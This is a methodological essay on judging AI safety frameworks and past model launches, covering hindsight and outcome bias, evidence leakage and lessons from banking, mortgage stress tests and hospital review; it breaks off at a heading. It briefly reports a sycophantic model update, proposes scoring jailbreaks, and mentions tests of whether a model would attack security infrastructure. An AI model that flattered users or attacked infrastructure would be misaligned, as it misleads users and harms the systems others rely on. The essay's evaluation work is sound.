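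Part of the difficulty was that governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The method would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low for added ability if weaker models could do the same things.

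A scale like this could be a useful measure of outcome, because testers could apply it without waiting for harm and the result would depend less on a model's popularity. But skilled testers would have to spend similar effort on every model, or the most closely studied models would look the worst. The companies drafting the scale also have a stake in how it rates their products, and jailbreaks are only one way a launch can go wrong.

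### Why a successful safeguard looks like a false alarm

A correct warning can look like a false alarm in the records if someone acted on it and prevented the harm. In the invented set, the framework flagged three releases that did harm. Suppose the framework had been in force when those models were launched, and the companies had responded with safeguards that prevented the harm in two of the three cases. The records would then show only two harmful releases, one flagged and one missed. Measured sensitivity would fall from 75% to 50%, and positive predictive value from 60% to 20%.

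If the safeguards had worked in all three cases, the only harmful launch left would be the one the framework missed. The framework's measured sensitivity would then be zero, even though it had prevented three of the four harmful launches.

GPT-6 Astra could produce this kind of false alarm. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and added safeguards before releasing it. If no major attack using Astra ever comes to light, the rating would count as a mistake in a simple comparison of ratings with outcomes.

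One solution is to judge the warning by what the model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI did something similar when it switched off its production safeguards and tested whether Astra would attack nearby security infrastructure. Such tests can show whether a rating was accurate, but not whether anyone would have used the ability to cause harm.

Testers could also apply a framework to launches by companies that had not adopted it, since its warnings could not have influenced them. This only partly solves the problem, because those companies may have added the same safeguards for their own reasons.

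A third approach is to record what the company did after each warning and look separately at the warnings it ignored. Those cases give a fairer test of whether harm follows a warning. But companies probably ignore the warnings they find least convincing, so the framework may look less accurate than it is.

### What the existing scores can separate

The published scores cover only a small part of their scales. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks between 8% and 34%, with eight at 20% or less. On existential safety, the Future of Life Institute gave two companies a D+, one a D and six an F.

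A scale can work even if all its scores are low, because the AUC depends only on their order. Scores ranging from 8% to 34% could separate good launches from bad ones perfectly if every bad launch came from a company near the bottom. But small errors can easily change the order when scores are close together.

The twelve framework scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points, or about 5 without Anthropic and OpenAI. If these were the true spreads and a single rater's errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, the rater's reliability (the intraclass correlation) would be 64/(64 + 16) = 0.80 for all twelve frameworks but 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61 for the remaining ten. Reliability would be lower for the ten because their scores are closer together, even though the rater's errors would be the same size.

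The same thing happened in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), where two AI models rated the quality of people's messages in online discussions. The models usually agreed exactly on some aspects, such as respect for groups, but their intraclass correlation on those aspects was fairly low because most messages got the same rating.

Ties are a more serious problem for the existential safety grades. Nine companies form 36 pairs, and in 16 of those pairs both companies have the same grade. The experts may well be right that all six companies with an F deserve it, but if some of the six go on to cause serious harm and others do not, no one could have used these grades to tell them apart.

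A company-level score cannot separate a company's harmful launches from its harmless ones, even if scores vary widely between companies. Suppose the 20 invented releases came from four companies, each with five launches, one of them harmful. Any score that is the same for all of a company's launches would then have an AUC of 0.5, however accurately it describes the company, because the harmful and harmless launches would have the same mix of scores.

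Scoring each version of a framework separately would help only a little. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force for both the sycophantic GPT-4o update that month and GPT-5.3-Codex ten months later, so both launches would get the same score.

### Do better scores go with fewer incidents?

Research on AI incidents has mostly tried to explain why failures happened or to describe patterns among them. Sidhu and colleagues write that forecasting is well established in aviation and epidemiology but has made little progress in research on AI incidents. They cite a study by Rao and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to testing companies' judgement by comparing the risks developers expected with the harms people reported. This comparison can show which harms developers overlooked, but not whether companies with better frameworks cause less harm.

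Stelling and colleagues assume that the scores can separate launches that went badly from those that did not. They suggest that adopting competitors' best commitments could make companies substantially safer if better frameworks go with lower risk, but they offer no data to test that condition.

Someone could compare the companies' scores with the MIT tracker's incident counts for each developer, but twelve companies are too few to learn much from. A correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

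The AI Safety Index already includes an indicator for major incidents in its current harms domain. A test of whether the Index predicts incidents would therefore have to leave that domain out and count only events after 3 June 2026, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

The first such events would make the Index look bad. Anthropic, which had the highest grade, released Fable 5 six days later and lost access to it within the week. The Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to the Sol model from OpenAI, which had the second-highest grade. This is most likely because these companies build some of the most capable models, which worry governments most. They also have many users and publish a lot about their own failures, so a study of logged incidents could easily find that companies with better grades have more incidents, even if good safety practices reduce harm.

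Comparing launches from the same company would remove much of this distortion, since a company's size, openness and fame change little from one launch to the next. That comparison requires a separate score for each release, which none of the published scorecards provides.

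## How much does knowing the outcome distort the judgement?

People who score past releases one at a time usually know how the famous ones turned out. Experiments in other fields suggest that this knowledge can reverse a verdict. In a mock negligence case, 24% of people who didn't know whether a flood would happen thought a city should pay for a precaution against it, while 58% of people who knew the flood had happened thought the city should have paid. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI releases.

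Four problems can distort the scoring of a past launch:

- Hindsight bias makes raters overestimate how likely the outcome looked beforehand.
- Outcome bias makes them think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if they know exactly what the odds were.
- Leakage means that evidence from after the release is in the file or in the rater's memory.
- Rubric overfitting happens when someone writes criteria with certain launches in mind and then tests the criteria on those same launches.

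### How likely did it look at the time?

The classic experiments on hindsight bias are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the real one.

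Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the students who had read an outcome thought it more likely than the students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was for a British victory, which students gave a 33.8% chance when they were told no ending and a 57.2% chance after reading that Britain had won. Reading an outcome raised its odds most when the outcome was unlikely.

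The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. They read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed Britain had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Fischhoff then told a new set of students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points.

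Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found an effect of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians.

The wider literature supports a real but modest bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability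 than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

### How a modest shift changes a verdict

A small shift in probability can change a decision that depends on a threshold. In Fischhoff's experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. At that rate, a rater who would have given a launch a 20% chance of going badly would say 33% after learning that it did. If the rule is to hold any model with more than a 25% chance of going badly, the rater's decision changes from "release" to "hold".

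The flood figures come from *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), which tested a decision of this kind. In the study, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

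Of 25 students who heard the evidence in a planning hearing, 6 voted to hire the operator. Another 26 heard the same witnesses in a trial set after a flood and were told to consider only what the city knew when it decided. Of these, 15 held the city liable. The setting may explain part of the difference, because a trial encourages people to assign blame. A review held after an AI scandal does too.

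In a third version, the judge also warned the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. This barely helped, and 14 of 25 still held the city liable. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a true reduction of nearly 30 points, but larger bodies of evidence are also discouraging. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

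One recent exception is Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*. A simple warning worked against hindsight bias in novices rating an offender's risk of reoffending, and professionals showed no significant bias to begin with. But the study had only about 50 novices and 50 professionals, divided among three conditions. In a study quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges showed the bias despite their professional training. Those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

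Hindsight could make a useless framework look accurate. Suppose a framework doesn't distinguish harmful launches from harmless ones, and raters who don't know the outcomes flag 24% of each group. If raters who know about the harm flag 58% of the harmful launches and still flag 24% of the harmless ones, the framework will appear to have a sensitivity of 58%, a specificity of 76% and an AUC of 0.67.

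### Blaming a decision for its result

Scoring a launch usually means judging a decision as well as estimating a risk. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied how outcomes affect people's judgements of decisions. They gave people the exact odds so that hindsight could not change their estimates of the risk. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated such decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

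Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

In another experiment, which involved gambles, people also judged a choice more favorably if the rejected option would have turned out badly. A company that holds back a model might therefore get less credit if a competitor releases a similar one without trouble.

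Outcome bias has replicated better than hindsight bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each shown only one ending. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although the tasks are different. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count.

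Experts reviewing real cases have the same problem. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, with identical care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the study's purpose, whether the care was appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

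The anaesthetists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice. Outcome bias would have less room to affect graders using a rubric to check whether a company ran a particular test than graders judging whether its testing was adequate. But the important questions about a launch often require judging adequacy, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

### One launch file, read with and without the ending

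OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good case for comparing the two readings. Suppose two raters get the same four facts from the launch review, and only one of them knows that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. They might plausibly read the file like this:

| Fact in the file | Without the ending | With the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests were generally good | The main reason to launch | Proof that the tests measured the wrong things |
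| Users in a small trial seemed to like the model | Reassuring | An early sign of flattery |
| Some experienced testers said it felt slightly off | A vague complaint with no test result behind it | The warning that OpenAI ignored |
| There was no launch test for sycophancy | One of many things OpenAI did not test | An obvious gap |

The rater who knows the outcome is likely to say that trouble was foreseeable, which is hindsight bias, and that launching was careless, which is outcome bias. Like Fischhoff's students, this rater may also find the testers' remark much more relevant than the other rater does. To know how relevant it was, the raters would need to know how often testers say such things about updates that turn out fine. If testers call half of all updates slightly off, the remark is almost no evidence of a problem with this one.

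The file also leaks information about the outcome, even to a rater who hasn't been told what happened, because it includes the testers' remark. OpenAI published that remark after the rollback, in a post explaining what it had missed. The remark would not appear in a file limited to what the public could read on 24 April. It could appear in a file of OpenAI's internal records from that date, but only among everything else the testers wrote.

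Suppose someone uses the case to write a new criterion: "Did the company check whether a reward based on users' ratings would weaken its other rewards?" The GPT-4o update would fail, but the criterion wouldn't apply to most other launches, or they would pass. It would get a perfect score on the launch that inspired it, but might never identify a problem in another launch.

### Why a rubric needs new launches

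Overfitting can happen without such an obviously tailored criterion. An author might test criteria on five launches that went badly and five that went well. A criterion unrelated to safety, and equally likely to flag or clear each launch, has a 5.5% chance of sorting at least eight of the ten correctly. If the author tries 50 independent criteria of this kind, there is a 94% chance that at least one will do that well. On new launches, that criterion would be right only half the time.

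Researchers who test language models on forecasting have a similar problem when they write questions after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined questions that other researchers had generated from news stories. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. In one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right by using shortcuts in the questions.

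The remedy is to finalize the rubric, publish it, and test it only on later launches. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends the equivalent for trading systems: repeatedly build a system on data from one period and test it on the next, with a gap, or embargo, between them. An embargo would suit AI launches too, because consecutive versions of a model share data and safeguards. The disadvantage is that this method is slow. If four releases a year caused harm, testers would need more than four years to collect the 18 harmful releases required to measure sensitivity to within 20 percentage points.

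### What an evidence freeze can keep out

An evidence freeze is meant to stop later information from leaking in through documents, but the dates on documents are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Companies can also correct their records. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer show the original figures.

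Archived copies, if someone saved them, show what a page said on a given date, but the selection of pages can still be biased. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Someone researching GPT-4o today could similarly find old complaints about flattery near the top of the results because of what happened later.

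Using a fixed list of document types would limit how much knowing the outcome affects the choice of evidence. The file for each launch could contain the framework in force, the original system card, the launch announcement and any outside tests published by the launch date. The person collecting these documents should not add others because they seem relevant to the outcome.

Freezing the file at the launch date does not stop raters from remembering what happened later. Organisers could limit the effect of this knowledge by requiring raters to cite a dated document from the file for every reason they give, much as *The New Quant* recommends that trading models cite evidence published before each decision. A rater could still give too much weight to a launch-day document, but reviewers could at least discard reasons that depend on later events.

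### Hiding the ending from people who know it

Hiding outcomes would remove both hindsight bias and outcome bias if raters really did not know them. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal for trials, in which jurors would decide whether a defendant was negligent before learning what harm followed. They doubt it would fully work, because jurors would probably realise that there had been an accident.

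A release's inclusion in a study can also give away its outcome. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" Anyone who gets this question in a 2025 test of settled questions can work out that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a rater who gets a file on a minor chatbot update may guess that it was chosen because it caused trouble. Organisers can weaken this clue by including uneventful releases of the same age and type, and by not telling raters how many of the releases went badly.

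Removing company names helps less, because an expert could still recognise the GPT-4o update from its date, its number of users or the mention of thumbs-up ratings. Removing all of these details would also remove evidence, since having 500 million weekly users is a good reason to be more careful. Organisers could give ranges instead of exact figures and recruit raters from fields such as medicine who don't follow AI closely, though these raters may miss technical problems.

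After scoring, every rater should try to name the launch and its outcome. If nearly everyone recognises a launch, organisers should leave it out of any measurement of discriminative power, but they can still use it to look for gaps in the framework.

For obscure launches, researchers could copy Caplan and colleagues and measure the bias directly. They would give all raters the same file, tell half that the launch went well and half that it went badly, and reveal the deception afterwards. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias, they would need about 30 raters per group if the bias is as large as in the flood experiment, or about 100 per group if it is the average size for hindsight bias. Either way, they would need far more raters than the seven experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel.

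### Scoring a launch before anyone knows

The most reliable remedy is to collect scores before the outcome exists. One group could score each new model from its system card in the week of release, seal the scores and open them a year later. A second group could then score the same documents knowing the outcome. The difference between the groups would show how much that knowledge changes the scores for AI launches. The comparison would work even for launches that later become famous.

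Asking people afterwards what they had expected is a poor substitute for a record made at the time. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports the same shift in memory, even though participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning it. A critic who says "I was worried about that launch at the time" should therefore get credit only if they wrote the worry down then.

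### Could an older AI model be the blind rater?

A language model trained before a launch cannot have learned the outcome. For the GPT-4o update, organisers could use DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3, whose weights anyone can download and run without internet access. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model cannot have learned in training about anything that happened after its release, provided nobody changes the weights or adds newer information to its instructions.

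A company's stated training cutoff is less reliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by default the model did not report a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that the answer may have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a possible visit.

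Instructing a newer model to ignore later information is unlikely to work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. It proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, tracing each claim to a date, and using only verified claims in the final answer.

Even a faint memory can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a leaked outcome pulls a model's forecast some fraction *w* of the way towards the truth. They measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

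share of the error removed = 1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give a launch a 40% chance of going badly, and the launch goes badly. The squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction. The distortion is greatest when an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well, as with the most famous AI launches.

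Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff doesn't work as a test for leakage, because models can do better on events closer to their cutoff even without leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which people usually take as a sign of leakage.

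One solution is to also test an older model whose training data predates all the outcomes. Suppose a newer model has an average error of 0.10 on launches before its training cutoff and 0.22 on launches after it, while the older model's errors on the same two sets are 0.20 and 0.24. The older model's results suggest that the later launches are harder by 0.04. The newer model's error rose by 0.12, so the remaining 0.08 is the estimated effect of leakage, and without leakage its error on the earlier launches would be about 0.18. This estimate is valid only if, without leakage, both models' errors would have changed by the same amount.

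Old models may also be poor at rating newer technology. A single model trained before all the launches in a study would have no information about recent agents or attacks. Using a different old model for each launch would avoid this, but then a difference between two scores might reflect the models rather than the launches. Old models are probably most useful as a check on human raters, since a large disagreement over a famous launch would suggest that knowing the outcome had affected the humans' scores.

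### When raters should use the outcome

Some of the change in people's views after an outcome is justified. Baron and Hershey's participants had all the information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. Outsiders who judge an AI company rarely know everything the company knew, so a bad outcome may be evidence that it knew something worrying or skipped a check. Baron and Hershey say that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew.

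Suppose 30% of launches are careless, and careless launches go badly 40% of the time, compared with 10% for careful ones. When a launch goes badly, the chance that it was careless rises from 30% to 63% (0.12/0.19). A rater who then thinks worse of the company is reasoning correctly. But if the file already contains everything the company knew, the outcome should not change the rater's view of the decision.

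Courts may also underuse this kind of evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that they have never systematically considered what an outcome shows about the earlier risk or the quality of a decision. Hindsight bias may be partly a side effect of learning. In experiments by Groß and colleagues, reported in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people who showed the bias also got better at estimating new cases.

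Investigators can hardly look for causes without knowing the outcome. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, so it could look for the reason, and it found that several harmless-looking changes had combined to cause the problem. That explanation is useful for designing the next launch test, but it is not evidence that the people who approved the update could have foreseen the problem. A rater who treats it as evidence of that will blame them for missing something that nobody had yet discovered.

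A study of past launches can therefore use outcomes as long as the raters finish all their scoring before they learn them. The order seems to affect later judgements too. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the same events both with and without hindsight, then tried to judge them without hindsight two weeks later. Those who had originally judged with hindsight last gave the real outcome a 63% chance on average, compared with 54% for those who had judged without hindsight last.

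## What have other regulated industries learned from judging past decisions?

Other industries have learned most from judging past decisions when outcomes were frequent and companies had to keep records. Banks compare predicted trading losses with actual losses every day, so they can detect a bad risk model within a year. Reactor accidents and Space Shuttle losses are too rare for this, so engineers study near misses or recalculate old risks using later knowledge.

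Judging past decisions is easier when there are many comparable cases, everyone agrees on the outcome, records are compulsory, and the system stays much the same over time. AI releases don't fully meet any of these conditions.

| What experts judged | Comparable cases | Agreed outcome | Compulsory records | Stable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading-loss models | About 250 days a year per bank | Yes | Yes | No, markets change |
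| Mortgage stress test | Many loans, but one housing crash | Yes | Yes | No, lending changed |
| Hospital care | Thousands of patients | Injury partly, fault hardly | Yes | Mostly |
| Drug approvals | Few | Partly | Yes | The drug, but not the alternatives |
| Nuclear reactors | Many faults, very few accidents | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Space Shuttle | 135 flights | Yes | Yes | No, NASA kept modifying it |
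| Chemical plant | One plant, several teams | None needed | Teams shared one set of documents | Yes |
| AI releases | Few, and they differ a lot | No | Partly | No |

AI companies come closest on records, because California and the EU now require some documents for the largest models.

### Banks' daily trading losses

A bank uses a risk model to estimate how much it could lose on its trading in a day. The estimate, called value at risk, is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the value at risk is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and each such day is called an exception.

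A backtest compares a risk model's past outputs with what then happened. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out an international standard for doing this. Supervisors count a bank's exceptions over 250 days and put its model in a green, yellow or red zone. If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability *p* of producing one, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is:

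P(*k*) = [250! / (*k*! (250 − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

An accurate model covers 99% of days, so *p* is 0.01. The Committee's figures show how often an accurate model and two bad ones would land in each zone:

| Zone | Exceptions | Accurate model (99%) | Bad model (98%) | Worse model (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
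| Red | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model therefore has about an 11% chance of being wrongly flagged, while a model that covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of passing. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank whose model covers 97% of days instead of 99% reports a loss figure about a fifth too low.

No single cutoff avoids both false alarms and missed bad models. Raising it from five exceptions to seven would reduce false alarms from 10.8% to 1.4%, but it would also let through 37.5% of models with only 97% coverage. This is why the Basle Committee chose three zones. In the yellow zone, supervisors normally require the bank to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic in all but very rare cases.

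The current rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* keep the same counts but call the middle zone amber. Banks must document and explain every exception. If a bank cannot produce the day's profit or its risk estimate, the day counts as an exception.

This rule is fair to banks because they know in advance which two numbers they must keep. AI companies have no comparable list of what to keep for each launch, so counting missing evidence against them is harder to justify.

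Counting exceptions in a backtest can also hide periods when a bank's loss estimates were inaccurate. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. But nearly all the exceptions came in clusters after June 2007. Before then, the banks' loss estimates had been roughly twice as high as they needed to be.

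This early caution was partly an artifact of measurement, because banks counted fees as trading income but left them out of their risk models. The models also reacted slowly because they relied on one to five years of past market data. A statistical model that responded quickly to recent swings in a bank's profits had fewer exceptions during the crisis, and those exceptions did not cluster.

Years of green results therefore gave supervisors little warning. UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Daily trading losses are only one of the things that can bring down a bank, and *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the financial trade press, concluded that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail or become distressed in the crisis.

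The backtest changed what banks had to do by tying the capital they must hold to the accuracy of their models. It also gave them a reason to be too cautious, because it penalises them for too many exceptions but not for too few. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the banks' estimates became too conservative again after the crisis.

AI companies have far too few releases to copy the Basel test. If a company promised that no more than 1% of its releases would cause serious harm, and the true rate was exactly 1%, it would still have an 18% chance of at least one harmful release in 20. If the true rate were 5%, it would have a 36% chance of none. Twenty releases would therefore provide little evidence of whether the company had kept its promise.

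### A stress test that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American home loans. A 1992 law told their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to test each quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions. OFHEO spent almost a decade designing the test. Both companies passed it in all 24 quarters it was in force, through June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

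In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen re-ran the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had based its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Even when the researchers gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates, the model forecast only a fifth to a quarter of the defaults that occurred during the crisis.

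They then tried two improvements. One was to re-estimate the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data. The other was to add information such as credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices. For each version, they calculated when expected losses under OFHEO's own bad scenario would have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45%:

| Version of the model | Losses exceed the minimum | Estimated loss when the government stepped in |
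|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added information | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

Updating helped because borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008 it was about 16 times as likely.

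OFHEO's bad scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are most at risk, and later fell 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the real crash. With the real price path and the best model, the test would have shown a capital shortage in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

These results support different conclusions about OFHEO. The agency could have re-estimated its model at the time, so it was at fault for not doing so. The earlier warning depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that a scenario that turned out too mild explains why the companies failed but does not prove that the test was badly designed. They are more critical of the assumption that prices would rise at first.

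OFHEO had reasons for leaving the model unchanged. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to apply, so the agency published every equation and parameter, and could change them only through formal rulemaking. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. But a fixed public formula let the companies predict their capital requirements and take risks that the formula did not measure well.

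The re-run came too late to change this test, but it is a warning for the annual stress tests that US banks now face. It also exposes a conflict for AI companies. Outsiders can test a framework most easily if the company publishes exact rules and doesn't change them, but fixed rules will become less accurate as models change. A company can avoid part of this conflict by keeping all old versions of the rules and applying them alongside the new one.

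OFHEO's test was also flawed because it covered only loans that the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Similarly, an AI launch test that covers only a model's current tools leaves out whatever developers connect to it later.

### Doctors judging hospital care

Hospitals have plenty of cases and must keep records, so they offer a good test of whether experts can agree on past mistakes. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewed 30,121 randomly chosen records from 51 hospitals in New York State. Two doctors independently judged whether treatment had caused each injury and whether anyone had been negligent. The study's second paper, *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991), reported that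 treatment had caused disabling injuries in 3.7% of patients.

Later researchers measured agreement between reviewers with larger samples than anyone has tried for AI. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) used 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 doctors. The study of the White House AI commitments had 480 pairs of scores from two people.

Reviewing more cases did not make fault easier to judge. When reviewers in Utah and Colorado independently read the same 500 records three times, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.4 for whether treatment had injured the patient but only about 0.2 for whether negligence had. Another study compared reviews using fixed criteria with doctors' own judgement. Kappa for complications was 0.59 in medical patients and 0.36 in surgical patients, but for quality of care it was 0.13 in medical patients and zero in surgical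 patients.

Unreliable judgements also make rare events look more common than they are. If better care could have prevented 50 of 1,000 deaths, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time about both kinds of death would correctly label 45 of the 50 as preventable but mislabel 95 of the other 950. The reviewer's total would be 140, almost three times the true number. If a death counted only when two such reviewers independently called it preventable, the expected total would be 50, although about ten of those would still be mistakes.

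In the best-known use of the Harvard data, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on that study and one other to estimate that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* found that the two studies supported the committee's figures for injuries, but that neither had defined a preventable injury or formally assessed how reliable judgements of preventability were.

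Hayward and Hofer (2001) had doctors review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans. The doctors thought that optimal care might have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. Their results implied 5,000 to 15,000 such deaths a year nationally, less than a sixth of the committee's upper estimate.

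The doctors in the two studies had judged the deaths fairly similarly. In a commentary, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) pointed out that the Harvard figure for preventable deaths was 8%, close to Hayward and Hofer's 6%. Much of the dispute was about what to count, because Hayward and Hofer also asked how many of the patients would have lived another three months. People reviewing past AI launches face the same choice. They could count a launch as preventable harm if better safeguards might have helped, or only if those safeguards would probably have changed what happened.

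The commentary also suggested that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted to show that things were not as bad as people said, because the Harvard numbers were already famous by then. The Harvard reviewers did not have that motive. Reviewers of AI launches who have followed the public arguments about a company could similarly want to show that it did better or worse than people say.

The Harvard study and the committee's report turned medical injury into a national issue, even though the death toll was uncertain. Showing that injuries were common may have been enough to do that. Blaming a particular hospital or doctor requires much better agreement among reviewers. People reviewing past AI releases have fewer cases and less consistent records, so they have even less reason to trust a single person's verdict on whether a company was careless.

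### Repeating old drug decisions

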